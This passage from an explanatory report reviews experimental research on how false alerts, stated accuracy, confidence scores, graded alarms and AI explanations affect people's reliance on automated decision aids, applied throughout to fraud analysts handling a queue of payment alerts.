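False alerts affected how students responded to both alerts and silence. Students who received them took 1.69 seconds to answer a true alert, longer than the 0.91 seconds that students with no alerts took to spot the same failures. They also followed the target badly before any alert had sounded in a round, with an average error of 243, compared with 98 to 131 for students with a perfect system or none. The false-alert system never missed a failure, so students had no need to watch the gauge while it was silent, but their joystick errors suggest that they did.

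Each group had only eight students, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain. The false-alert system was also unusually unhelpful, sounding in 72 of the 80 rounds. But Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler found a similar asymmetry with more accurate systems in the digit-search experiment described earlier.

Dixon and colleagues suggest three reasons why false alerts might make people rely less on a system when it is silent. Frequent alerts may interrupt people so often that they neglect their other work. False alerts are also easier to notice than misses, so people may conclude that the whole system is unreliable. Finally, people may check the gauge in advance to be ready for the next alert.

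The digit-search experiment casts some doubt on the idea that false alerts matter more than misses because they are easier to notice. Its participants saw a cue in both cases and learned after each answer whether they had been right, so misses were as visible as false alerts. People may instead be more afraid of missing something than of acting needlessly. If so, any loss of confidence in the system will make them wary of relying on it when it gives no alert.

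In *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, Wiczorek and Meyer tested the role of this fear with 72 students. The task was again to find a 3 among blurred digits, but half the students were told that it represented cancer screening and half that it represented sorting two types of tissue. They could look at a picture again for a small penalty. Among students whose system was prone to false alerts, the cancer group often looked again after both kinds of cue, while the tissue group looked again less than any other group in the experiment.

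Students also looked again more often after "no target" than after "target" when the two cues were equally accurate, which supports the idea that people especially want to avoid misses. But the tissue group did the same, even though neither answer was supposed to be more dangerous for them. The researchers suspect that searching for a 3 made its absence feel like a possible miss even in that group.

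### Whether trust explains the response

A common explanation of the cry wolf effect is that false alerts reduce people's trust in a system, so they ignore it. Wiczorek and Manzey, in *Is Operators' Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?*, tested this explanation with 56 students in the chemical-plant task. The first experiment by Manzey and colleagues had the same number of students, with the same sex ratio and average age, so the two papers almost certainly describe the same people.

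After the practice session, the students estimated how many of the system's alerts had been true, which gave a measure of perceived precision. They later marked their trust in the alerts on a 20-centimetre line. Perceived precision predicted the response rate well, with a correlation of 0.65. Trust was only weakly related to either one, with correlations of 0.30 and 0.35. Perceived precision still predicted how often students acted when the researchers held trust constant, which suggests that trust did not account for the relationship.

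Trust was lowest at 50% precision and somewhat higher at 10%, where nine alerts in ten were false. The researchers suggest that students were rating how predictable the alerts were. When alerts are nearly always false, a person can confidently assume nothing is wrong and ignore them. Ignoring these alerts was also the best way to score points, because both kinds of mistake carried the same penalty and students had no way to check the alerts.

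Trust may matter more in ordinary fraud work than in this study, which used a single trust rating and tested students who could not check alerts and so had little chance to learn how the system worked. But Schuler found a similar gap between trust and behaviour when people could check. In the group with 18% precision, average trust was 48 out of 100 at both the start and the end, while the share of alerts ignored without a check rose more than fourfold. An operator who waits for trust ratings to fall before dealing with false alerts may act too late.

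### When people keep responding

Some studies of skilled work have found little harm from false alerts. In 2009 Wickens, Rice and colleagues examined how air traffic controllers responded to alerts that two aircraft were getting too close. Controllers at centres with more false alerts were no slower to respond to true alerts and no more likely to miss them. Controllers had often redirected an aircraft before the alert sounded. They watch the traffic continuously, so an alert is rarely their only evidence of a problem.

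Wickens and Colcombe found that extra false alerts could improve performance. Student pilots kept a simulated aircraft on course while a cockpit display warned them of possible collisions. In the first experiment, the system made ten misses and ten false alerts for every 80 aircraft. In the second, which used a lower alert threshold, it made four misses and 16 false alerts. The pilots complied less with the second system, but they judged collisions more accurately and flew better.

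This result conflicts less with the one from Dixon and colleagues than it seems to. The lower threshold reduced precision only from 78% to 72%, whereas the false-alert system in the gauge experiment had a precision of 56%. The pilots could also see the other aircraft on the display, and those who took longer to respond had better evidence because the paths of the two aircraft became clearer with time. Waiting can help a fraud analyst in the same way if the bank can hold the payment, but not if the money has already gone.

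False alerts may do less harm when people can see a good reason for them. In a 2007 driving study, Lees and Lee distinguished collision warnings with no apparent cause from warnings about a real situation that turned out not to need a response. The unexplained warnings reduced drivers' trust and compliance, while the understandable ones increased both. Similarly, an analyst may doubt the next alert more after seeing nothing unusual in a flagged payment than after learning that the customer had just moved house.

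Expertise should also help, because experienced analysts can often use a few details to tell alerts apart, while matching and extreme responding are ways of dealing with alerts that all look alike. The neonatal nurses whom Bitan and colleagues observed ignored most alarms but were more likely to treat a baby after the longer ones. This selective response is better than either laboratory pattern, provided the details distinguish true alerts from false ones. Almost all the experiments on alarms used students, so there is little direct evidence on fraud analysts.

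A fraud team whose alerts have 16.7% precision is therefore most likely to show a cry wolf effect if it has a long queue, other urgent work and alerts that show no reason for suspicion. With enough time and useful data, the same team may check nearly every alert.

### How many frauds each threshold stops

The difference between these two outcomes can change which threshold is best. In the running example, the system flags 400 of the day's 500 frauds among its 2,390 alerts. Suppose a higher threshold reduces recall from 80% to 60% and the false positive rate from 2% to 0.3%. The system then raises about 600 alerts, of which 300 are true, a precision of 50%.

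If analysts match probabilities, acting on the same share of alerts as are correct without looking at the payments, they will act on 16.7% of alerts at the lower threshold and stop about 67 of the 400 flagged frauds. At the higher threshold they will act on half the alerts and stop about 150 of 300. Frauds stopped equal total frauds times recall times precision, so tripling precision outweighs losing a quarter of recall. Analysts will also refuse about 150 legitimate payments instead of about 330.

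Cross-checking can reverse the ranking. If analysts check every alert and recognise every fraud, they stop 400 frauds at the lower threshold and 300 at the higher one. The table compares these results with three less idealised cases.

| What analysts do | Frauds stopped with 2,390 alerts | Frauds stopped with about 600 alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Act blindly on a share equal to precision | 67 | 150 |
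| Check every alert | 400 | 300 |
| Check up to 1,000 alerts in random order | 167 | 300 |
| Respond like people early in the Schuler experiment | 368 | 300 |
| Respond like people late in the Schuler experiment | 260 | 282 |

The last two rows use the response rates of the groups whose alerts had 18% and 46% precision, and assume that every check gives the right answer. At the start of the session, people in the 18% group acted on or checked 92% of alerts, which was enough to make the lower threshold better. By the end they acted on or checked 65%, and the higher threshold was slightly better. A trial of a new threshold that lasts only a few days could therefore favour a setting that does worse once analysts are used to it.

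The third row depends on the order of the queue. If analysts check the 1,000 highest-scoring payments instead of a random 1,000, they will find 335 frauds at the lower threshold, according to the ranking in the previous section, and that threshold will again stop more fraud. In general, if analysts check everything at the higher threshold, the lower one stops more fraud only if they catch more than three-quarters of the frauds it flags.

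## Deciding what to tell analysts about the system's accuracy

An operator can tell analysts how accurate the system is overall, show a confidence score with each alert, or sort alerts into grades such as "possible" and "likely". Overall accuracy is the simplest to state, but it is also the easiest for analysts to misread.

### Why a 95% accurate system can raise mostly false alerts

Accuracy is the share of all cases that a system classifies correctly, including the legitimate payments it lets through. In the running example of 100,000 payments, the system correctly flags 400 frauds and passes 97,510 legitimate payments, so it is 97.9% accurate, although five in six of its alerts are false. A system with the same recall and 95% accuracy would make 5,000 mistakes: 100 missed frauds and 4,900 false alerts. Only 7.5% of its alerts would be correct. A system that never raised an alert would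 be 99.5% accurate, because only 500 of the payments are fraudulent.

An analyst who hears "98% accurate" may reasonably expect most alerts to be right. A count is harder to misread because it names the group it describes:

> In March, about 100 of every 600 alerts turned out to be fraud, whereas about 3 of every 600 payments picked at random would be. The system missed about 1 in 5 of the frauds we know of.

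The second sentence is included because one in six sounds poor, even though a flagged payment is over 30 times as likely to be fraudulent as a random one. The third gives recall, which an analyst needs when deciding how far to rely on the absence of an alert. The operator should also give customers time to complain before publishing the count.

### Stated accuracy and experience

In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) tested how people respond when they are told one accuracy figure for a model and then see another. In their first experiment, 1,994 online workers predicted whether people at 40 speed-dating events wanted to see their dates again. After each prediction, they saw the model's answer and could change their own. The researchers told some workers that the model had been 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% accurate in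 earlier tests, and gave others no figure. The model's answers were the same for everyone. Halfway through, a screen showed each person their own accuracy so far and the model's, which was always 80%.

He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) report in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* that high stated accuracy modestly increased people's reliance on a model. People who were given no figure switched to the model's answer in about 30% of disagreements. A stated accuracy of 60% or 70% made no difference to this rate, while 90% or 95% raised it. Even then, people's final answers matched the model's only about 80% of the time. The stated figure explained about 6% of the variation in switching before the halfway screen and 1.4% afterwards.

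Two further experiments by Yin and colleagues varied the model's record. When the screen showed that the model had been right only 55% of the time, people told it was 90% accurate no longer relied on it detectably more than people told it was 60% accurate. The difference remained when the screen showed a perfect record. In the last experiment, with 1,042 people, a better record increased reliance whatever the stated accuracy, and a stated accuracy of 90% still had more influence than one of 50%.

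In these studies, participants' "experience" of the model was another number on a screen, which covered every case. Fraud analysts form their impression over weeks, from alerts alone, and never learn how some cases ended. An inflated accuracy figure may be especially risky for them. Participants generally trusted the model more after learning that it had outperformed them, but not when its record fell well short of its stated accuracy. Analysts who are told the system is "98% accurate" and then find that five in six alerts are false may feel similarly misled, although both figures are correct.

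He and colleagues tested whether people under-rely on accurate systems because they find percentages hard to understand. In their main study, 281 people judged loan applications with help from a system whose stated accuracy was 75%. Some also read an analogy that explained this figure by comparing it to a more familiar subject. A follow-up study gave 248 people analogies from several subjects. The analogies had a limited effect on how much people said they trusted the system and did not affect whether they followed it at the right times, even among people with weak number skills. The researchers suspect that participants overestimated their own ability to judge loans. If so, clearer wording may correct analysts' view of the system without reducing their overconfidence in their own judgement.

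### When people see the system make mistakes

In 2015 Dietvorst and colleagues found that people stop trusting an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even if it outperforms human forecasters. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion. In 2019 Logg and colleagues described the opposite tendency, algorithm appreciation. Their participants trusted predictions about music charts and romantic matches more when they believed an algorithm, not a human expert, had made them.

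The two findings come from different conditions. Dietvorst's participants had watched the algorithm fail, while Logg's were comparing its advice with another person's. The preference for the algorithm among Logg's participants weakened when the alternative was their own judgement. In other experiments that Yin and colleagues summarise, people distrusted a recommender system that predicted which jokes others would find funny, although it did better than human recommenders. This suggests that aversion is stronger in matters of taste. People in these experiments were also more willing to use an algorithm when they could adjust its answer slightly.

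People are therefore most likely to favour a system's advice over a person's when the system is new, answers a factual question and has no visible record of failure. Fraud analysts see false alerts every day and can compare the system with their own judgement, which makes aversion more likely, though being able to overrule it may make them more tolerant. Showing analysts their own error rate beside the system's could also help, since participants in the speed-dating experiments seem to have compared the two. The comparison is fair only if both rates cover the same cases.

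The timing of a system's errors may affect trust as well as their number. In *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, Malamas and Koutras (2026) had people sort simulated security alerts with advice from an AI system. Those who received misleading advice early kept checking and overruling the system after it improved, while those who first received a run of good advice came to accept it almost automatically. This evidence is weak because Malamas and Koutras do not report how many people took part. They also write that everyone saw the same alerts in the same order, so it is unclear how some people met errors earlier than others. In a study using a simulated production line, Yu and colleagues found that failures affected trust more than successes did, but that trust eventually settled at a level that tracked the system's accuracy.

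If early errors have a lasting effect, chance alone will give analysts different views of the same system. At 16.7% precision, about 16% of new analysts will see only false alerts in their first ten. An operator can reduce these differences by starting training with a representative set of past alerts whose outcomes are known. Correcting the system may also change analysts' opinions of it. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) reports that giving feedback affects how accurate people think a system is, and that the size of the effect depends on how subjective the task is.

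### Disclosing the quality of a lie detector

Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, tested whether disclosure protects people from a bad adviser. They used transcripts of a 1950s American game show in which three contestants all claimed to be the same person. Each of 545 participants read five transcripts and picked the contestant they thought was telling the truth in each. They then saw an AI system's picks and could switch to them. Participants earned a $3 bonus if their final answer to a randomly chosen transcript was right.

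The picks came from a language model that was right 56% of the time overall. The researchers chose transcripts to create advisers that were right in one, two or three cases out of five. Half the participants learned their adviser's accuracy before deciding whether to switch. The table shows how often participants switched and how the share of correct answers changed between their first and final answers.

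| Adviser's accuracy | Switched, accuracy hidden | Switched, accuracy disclosed | Change in correct answers, hidden | Change in correct answers, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 14% | −5 points | +0.4 points |
| 40% | 24% | 17% | −2 points | +2 points |
| 60% | 25% | 23% | about +10 points | about +10 points |

When people weren't told how accurate their adviser was, they relied on all three advisers about equally. They expected about 60% accuracy whichever adviser they had, so disclosing the actual accuracy reduced reliance on the two that fell short and barely affected reliance on the one that met expectations. Only the five-point loss and the two ten-point gains were statistically significant.

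The benefit for people with the worst adviser is less certain than it appears in the table. The two groups finished almost level, at 26% correct when accuracy was hidden and 25% when it was disclosed. The group that learned the accuracy avoided a loss only relative to its own lower starting point. It could also have done better, because an adviser that is right 20% of the time with three options is worse than chance. A person who rejected its pick and chose randomly between the other two would be right 40% of the time.

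A low figure means something very different in fraud detection, where an alert with 16.7% precision is far better than chance. An analyst who reacts to "17%" as these participants reacted to "20%" would discount useful alerts, which is another reason to state the base rate alongside precision. The participants also judged only five cases each and got no feedback until the end, so their behaviour is probably a better guide to analysts' first days with a new system than to their second year, when experience may outweigh any stated figure.

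### Confidence scores and calibration

A single precision figure hides large differences between alerts, but a calibrated score on each alert can show them. The table adds invented scores from an overconfident model to the 2,390 alerts in the running example.

| Alerts by rank | Average score shown | Frauds | Actual share of frauds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | 90% | 260 | 52% |
| 501–1,000 | 75% | 75 | 15% |
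| 1,001–2,390 | 60% | 65 | 4.7% |

A calibrated model would show averages of 52%, 15% and about 5%. To recalibrate the scores, the operator replaces each one with an estimate of how often past payments with similar scores proved fraudulent. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) uses two common methods on security alerts. One fits an S-shaped curve that converts raw scores into probabilities, and the other allows any curve that never falls as the raw score rises. Both generally keep the queue in the same order, apart from possible ties, so recalibration matters mainly when people read the number or compare it with a cut-off.

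Experiments have found mixed results on how much people use these confidence scores. In a study by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, people switched to an AI system's answer more often when its confidence was high, but in one by Green and colleagues, confidence scores did not make people's decisions more accurate (both as described by He and colleagues). Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, tested confidence together with stated and observed accuracy. Confidence had little effect on trust and both kinds of accuracy had more, according to the summary in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025).

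If analysts do follow the scores, miscalibration will cause mistakes. An analyst who trusts the 75% in the table and declines all 500 payments in that group will stop 75 frauds and refuse 425 legitimate customers. An underconfident model would lead analysts to dismiss payments they should have examined. However, *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* describes a 2022 experiment in which presenting AI models as more confident than they were improved people's final decisions. This could happen when people would otherwise rely too little on good advice, but an analyst who works with inflated scores every day may learn to ignore them.

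Accurate scores can also mislead analysts. A payment with a 5% chance of fraud looks safe, but under the cost rule described earlier, any payment above 2.5% is worth reviewing. Chowdhury and Tanvir propose showing a calibrated score with a cost-based recommendation. If a missed attack costs ten times as much as a false alarm, the recommendation under their formula is to escalate any alert with at least a 9.1% chance of being an attack (1 ÷ 11).

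In a simulation without human participants, misleading confidence displays greatly increased the number of missed attacks. More misses were inevitable because the simulation assumed that analysts with a misleading display would escalate only alerts scoring at least 70%, compared with 50% in the baseline. The design also has a safeguard that escalates "high uncertainty" alerts even when they fall below the cut-off. It defines high uncertainty as a probability of 45% to 55%, so with a cut-off of 9.1% the safeguard never applies. An analyst can be very unsure whether a payment is fraudulent and still have a clear reason to review it.

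### When people doubt a confident accusation

Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) found in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* that a high score made people less willing to follow the system. They showed 373 members of the public ten short statements each about surgery, car accidents or missed deadlines, half of them lies. More than half the statements in the full set came with a possible insurance motive, such as exaggerating side effects to get more compensation.

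Each statement came with a verdict from what participants believed was an AI lie detector. A slider showed the verdict on a scale from −50, a confident "lie", to +50, a confident "truth". Participants gave their own judgement on an identical slider that started at zero. One group heard that the system was 54% accurate and the other heard 89%, and the verdicts each group saw were correct at the rate it had heard.

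When the system called a statement a lie, participants' ratings were on average 22 points closer to "truth" than the system's in the 54% group and 17 points closer in the 89% group. When it called a statement true, their ratings differed from the system's by only 8 and 3 points respectively, in the other direction. The gap widened as the system's confidence that a statement was a lie increased. Participants who thought they were better than the system at spotting lies tended to differ more from its verdicts.

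Participants also lost much of the better system's advantage. The researchers used the area under the curve (AUC) to measure how well ratings separated truth from lies. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher truth rating than a randomly chosen lie, so guessing gives 0.50. The better system scored 0.90 alone, but people using it scored 0.76. The weaker system scored 0.54 alone and people using it scored 0.57, which was not a significant difference.

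"Reject" is a strong word for these results, because the experiment measured distance on a slider, and people could move a long way without changing the verdict. Someone who answers −20 to every accusation agrees each time, but is 5 points away from a verdict of −25 and 25 points away from one of −45. Caution about extreme ratings could therefore produce some of the effect, but it cannot easily explain why people's deviations grew with confidence for accusations and not for verdicts of "truth". That difference fits the researchers' suggestion that people assume honesty by default and are reluctant to call someone a liar.

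The confidence levels were also random, so a confident verdict was no more likely to be right than a less confident one. Participants could not have known this, but they had no good reason to follow confident verdicts more closely. Distrust of confident accusations would do more harm with a calibrated system, where those accusations are the most reliable. Participants had no financial incentive to be accurate. The interaction between confidence, accuracy and type of verdict also disappeared when the researchers restored the 120 people they had excluded, nearly all for failing attention checks.

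The effect should be weaker among fraud analysts than among these participants. Analysts can inspect data instead of relying on a written story, and declining a card payment often protects the cardholder from a thief rather than accusing the cardholder of lying. The results are more relevant to insurance investigators and to analysts who decide whether a customer is a money mule. Even in those jobs, overruling a confident alert may be correct, because most of the people a fraud system flags may be innocent, whereas half the statements in the experiment were lies.

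### Sorting alerts into grades

A likelihood alarm replaces a single kind of alert with two or more grades that differ in precision. It gives people some of the information in a confidence score without a number to interpret. *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, a 2014 experiment by Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, compared one, two and three grades in the chemical-plant task described earlier. The 44 students could not check containers and learned the true precision of every grade before the main session.

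All three systems raised 68 alerts for 100 containers, and about 29 of those alerts were correct. The last two columns of the table show estimated results, assuming students chose at random among alerts of the same grade.

| System | Alerts in each grade and their precision | Alerts acted on | Faulty containers repaired | Good containers repaired needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One grade | 68 at 43% | 38 | 16 | 22 |
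| Two grades | 16 at 88%, 52 at 29% | 16 and 12 | 18 | 10 |
| Three grades | 16 at 88%, 18 at 50%, 34 at 18% | 16, 12 and 1 | 20 | 9 |

Students made significantly fewer wrong decisions with two grades than with one, and fewer still with three. The improvement came from fewer needless repairs. Wiczorek and colleagues found no significant reduction in misses, although the estimates in the table are in that direction and a larger study might have detected one. The benefit may also depend more on where the thresholds lie than on the number of grades. With three grades, students ignored almost every alert in the lowest grade, so they may have been treating the system as a single alarm with a higher threshold.

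Ignoring the lowest grade made sense for these students, because both kinds of mistake carried the same penalty and 82% of those alerts were false. Doing so would be expensive in fraud work. If the operator divided the 2,390 alerts in the running example into the three groups shown earlier, even the lowest grade would be worth reviewing under the cost rule. Its label should therefore give both the odds and the action, for example "Possible fraud, about 1 in 20: check the address and device". With only "possible" on the label, each analyst has to decide whether to open the alert.

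## Judging when an explanation helps people spot a wrong alert

Operators add explanations to alerts partly to help analysts tell correct alerts from false ones. Researchers have two main accounts of how explanations affect this judgment. One is that an explanation makes any verdict look competent, so people accept more verdicts, both correct and wrong. The other is that people weigh the effort of checking a verdict against the risk of trusting it, so an explanation helps when it makes checking much easier than doing the task alone.

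### Explanations that persuade

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in earlier experiments that seemed to favour explanations, the AI was much more accurate than the people using it. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people working alone were right 51% of the time. People who saw the AI's answer with an explanation were right 75% of the time, which was still below the 87% the AI achieved alone. The problem is that anything that made people agree with the AI more often, including blind trust, would have raised their score.

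Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks and examples on which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 online workers and kept those who passed a short screening test. The workers judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the US law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. All workers who had the AI's help saw its answer and a confidence score, and some also saw an explanation. Explanations for reviews were highlighted text, chosen by LIME or by an expert, and explanations for logic questions were short written arguments. Workers learned after every answer whether they had been right, and they earned more for accuracy.

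People who saw the AI's answer and confidence score, without an explanation, were more accurate than either people or the AI alone. On beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, the AI scored 84%, and the two together scored 89%. Adding explanations did not significantly change overall accuracy on any task. But on beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong, as the persuasion account predicts.

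Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a review, explaining its answer improved people's accuracy by 5%. Most people could spot these mistakes without help, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants learned to rely on the AI less after seeing obvious errors. The researchers also showed participants evidence for the opposite answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with its uncertain answers less often, but their final accuracy did not improve, since doubting an answer only helps people who can work out the right one.

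Later experiments also link persuasion to over-reliance. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), people who trusted the system more agreed with it more often but were worse at keeping their own correct answer when the system was wrong, so trust did not correlate significantly with accuracy. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 24 of the 80 people who saw only an AI's prediction were more accurate than the AI. The share was similar among people who saw neutral explanations and lower among those who saw explanations designed to persuade, although this result was exploratory.

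Persuasion does more damage in a fraud queue than in these experiments because most fraud alerts are false. Suppose an explanation leads analysts to decline an extra 10% of all flagged payments, whether fraudulent or not. In the running example of 2,390 alerts, they would stop 40 more frauds and refuse 199 more legitimate payments, which is about five extra mistakes for every extra correct decision. With an AI that was right on 84% of reviews, the same shift would have produced about five extra correct decisions for every extra mistake. If stopping a fraud saves $200, declining the extra payments saves money only when a wrong refusal costs less than about $40.

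### Explanations that make checking cheaper

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that over-reliance is a choice people make about effort. In many earlier experiments, checking the explanation took about as much work as doing the task. For instance, someone answering a question about a passage might as well read the passage as read the AI's argument for its answer. An explanation that takes this much work to check gives people little reason to check more often.

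Five studies tested this idea by having 731 online participants solve mazes. Each maze had four possible exits, only one of which was real, and a simulated AI suggested one. It was right 80% of the time. The explanation was a highlighted path from the start to the suggested exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

The first study used mazes of 10 by 10, 25 by 25 and 50 by 50 squares. The highlighted path had no clear effect on over-reliance in the small and medium mazes but reduced it in the large ones. Solving a large maze alone is slow compared with checking whether the highlighted path crosses a wall. In the second study, some people received written directions ("left, up, right") instead of the highlighted path. They accepted more wrong suggestions than people who saw the highlighted path, and about as many as people who saw no explanation.

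In a third study, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and the 15 people who saw this version accepted none of the wrong suggestions. In the fourth study, people relied less on wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent.

The result for written directions counts against the persuasion account. If the mere presence of an explanation persuaded people, the directions should have increased over-reliance, and they did not. But the mazes made checking unusually easy, because every wrong suggestion came with a visible flaw that everyone could recognise. Explanations of fraud alerts rarely contain a flaw as obvious as a line through a wall.

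Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that only explanations that help a person verify an AI's answer can help the two do better together than either does alone. They compare the cases where explanations are useful to mathematical problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check.

Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier papers by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. In 24 cases it did not, including the fraud experiment by Jesus and colleagues. In 21 of those 24, people given the AI's answer and an explanation did no better than the better of the person or the AI alone. In the other three they did better, but so did people who saw only the AI's answer and confidence. In all five cases where the explanation allowed verification, people with the AI did better than either alone. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the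 results after they were public, which could have influenced their judgement.

Checking an explanation can often confirm an answer but not refute it. If a suggested path through a maze crosses a wall, that path is invalid, but another route may still lead to the same exit. An explanation's usefulness also depends on the question. Fok and Weld expect a path to one exit to be little help when a person has to say which of three exits is closest, because the person needs paths to all three to compare them. A fraud alert that lists only suspicious facts has a similar gap, because the analyst has to choose between fraud and a legitimate purchase but sees evidence only for fraud.

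In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of source text and AI-written explanations on how well people spot errors. Participants checked answers that an AI system had supposedly extracted from science articles, and 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three passages that best matched the answer, and a third had a language model's explanation of why the answer was appropriate. Passages and explanations both made people faster. People with passages judged about as accurately as those with the full article, but people with explanations caught fewer errors. Faster decisions can therefore mean that checking has become easier or that people have stopped checking.

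The model in this experiment was instructed to justify every answer, including the wrong ones. That makes the test harsh, but a system that explains its own alerts similarly gives reasons for the false ones.

Better models do not necessarily give reasons that are easier to check. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) asked 19 students to judge answers to competition mathematics questions. The students were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the model's justification. The sample is too small to show that the justifications did harm, but the results give no sign that they helped.

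Zhu and colleagues then used language models as judges to test many more answers. The most accurate models tended to produce justifications that made errors harder to catch. Adding outside information, such as the result of a fact-check or a comparison with the model's other attempts at the same problem, made errors easier to catch, but rewording the justifications did not.

An explanation also has to give people information they don't already have. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) re-analysed two earlier experiments and found that explanations improved decisions about deceptive text but did little to help people judge whether a text was positive or negative. In the second task, the explanations contained little information that people lacked. Similarly, highlighting a customer's new address will do little to help an analyst who always looks at the address first.

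### What the meta-analyses found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The researchers expressed differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If accuracy scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a g of 0.1 is a difference of one percentage point.

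In Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis, people with AI did better on average than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The combination did worse than the AI alone when the AI was the stronger of the two (g = −0.54), but better than either alone when people were stronger (g = 0.46). One of the pooled papers used the same design for several tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. On bird photographs, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to overrule the AI.

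Fraud review may be more like the bird photograph task, because an analyst who looks at the customer's history should be able to do better than one who accepts every alert when only 16.7% of alerts are correct.

Explanations made no significant difference to these results, but that finding compares experiments that used explanations with others that did not, and they differed in many other ways. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, more directly compared people who saw AI advice with an explanation and people who saw the advice alone. Across 7,706 participants, explanations improved performance by a g of 0.09, or just under one percentage point in the example above. The gain was 0.05 and not statistically significant in studies with a low risk of bias, and 0.28 in those with a high risk. Haag found no significant difference between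 feature attributions, similar past cases and explanations of what would have changed the AI's answer.

Explanations may have an average effect near zero because they help people accept correct advice but also lead them to accept wrong advice about as often, as with the beer reviews. An operator therefore needs separate results for correct and false alerts.

Some reviews are more favourable to explanations because they attribute the benefit of the AI's advice to the explanation. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports better diagnostic performance in 23 of 34 studies, but most of the studies compared clinicians before and after they received help, or measured their agreement with the AI. In one, accuracy rose from 82.5% to 88.5% when clinicians received AI assistance and explanations together, so the explanation's share of the gain is unknown. *Beyond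 AI advice* (2026) found that expert dermatologists did no better with explained advice than with plain advice.

Feedback may explain some of the variation. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, found that only ten of the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis had told participants the correct answers as they worked. When people working with an AI had explanations but no feedback, they did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.31). When they had both explanations and feedback, they did better (g = 0.3), but the plausible range, −0.18 to 0.48, includes zero. None of the papers assigned feedback at random, so other differences between the experiments could be responsible.

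Feedback alone does not seem to make explanations useful. Bansal and colleagues gave feedback after every answer, and adding explanations to confidence scores still did not help. In the maze studies, participants had feedback only during training, yet the highlighted path reduced over-reliance in large mazes. Fraud analysts usually learn outcomes late or never, so they need explanations they can check when they review the alert.

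The newest meta-analysis, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers generative AI, such as chatbots. It uses AI agents to find new papers and extract their results on a regular schedule. The October 2026 run covered 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) and again did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.35), although only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed the second comparison. Experiments with explanations showed larger gains over people working alone. This finding was exploratory, and persuasion could explain it, because people who follow a stronger AI more often will score higher whether or not they can spot its mistakes.

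*Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, a study of people reading radiology reports, found clear exceptions to the averages. Some participants and the AI both started with the wrong answer, and those participants switched to the right one after seeing the AI's explanation. An explanation can expose a mistake if it shows the reader something that does not fit.

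### Two ways to explain the same alert

Suppose a customer with a four-year-old account orders $650 headphones and the system flags the payment. The alert could show either of these lines:

> Unusual device: +0.3

> Device first seen today; click to view login history

The first line is a feature attribution. An analyst cannot check its number without running the model, and "unusual" could mean new to this customer or rare among all customers. On the persuasion account, the precise number makes the alert more believable whether or not the payment is fraudulent. The line saves the analyst no work on the checking-effort account, because they still have to look up the device's history.

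The second line makes a claim about the customer's account and links to the record that would confirm or refute it. The analyst might find any of the following:

| Login history | What the analyst learns |
|---|---|
| The same phone logged in last week with older software | The claim is false, because the system mistook an update for a new device |
| A new phone, with the old one last used yesterday in the same city | The claim is true, but the customer may have bought a phone |
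| A new phone in another country, and a password reset ten minutes before the order | The claim is true, and there is separate evidence that someone has taken over the account |

The link lets the analyst verify the claim that the device is new, but a new device is only part of the case for fraud. How much the claim matters depends on how often it is true of correct and false alerts. Suppose the device is new in 60% of the 400 correct alerts in the running example and in 20% of the 1,990 false ones. That gives 240 frauds and 398 legitimate payments with a new device, so the chance of fraud rises from 16.7% to about 38% if the device is new and falls to about 9% if it is not. Neither figure is enough to decide the case, but the difference is large enough to justify a short check.

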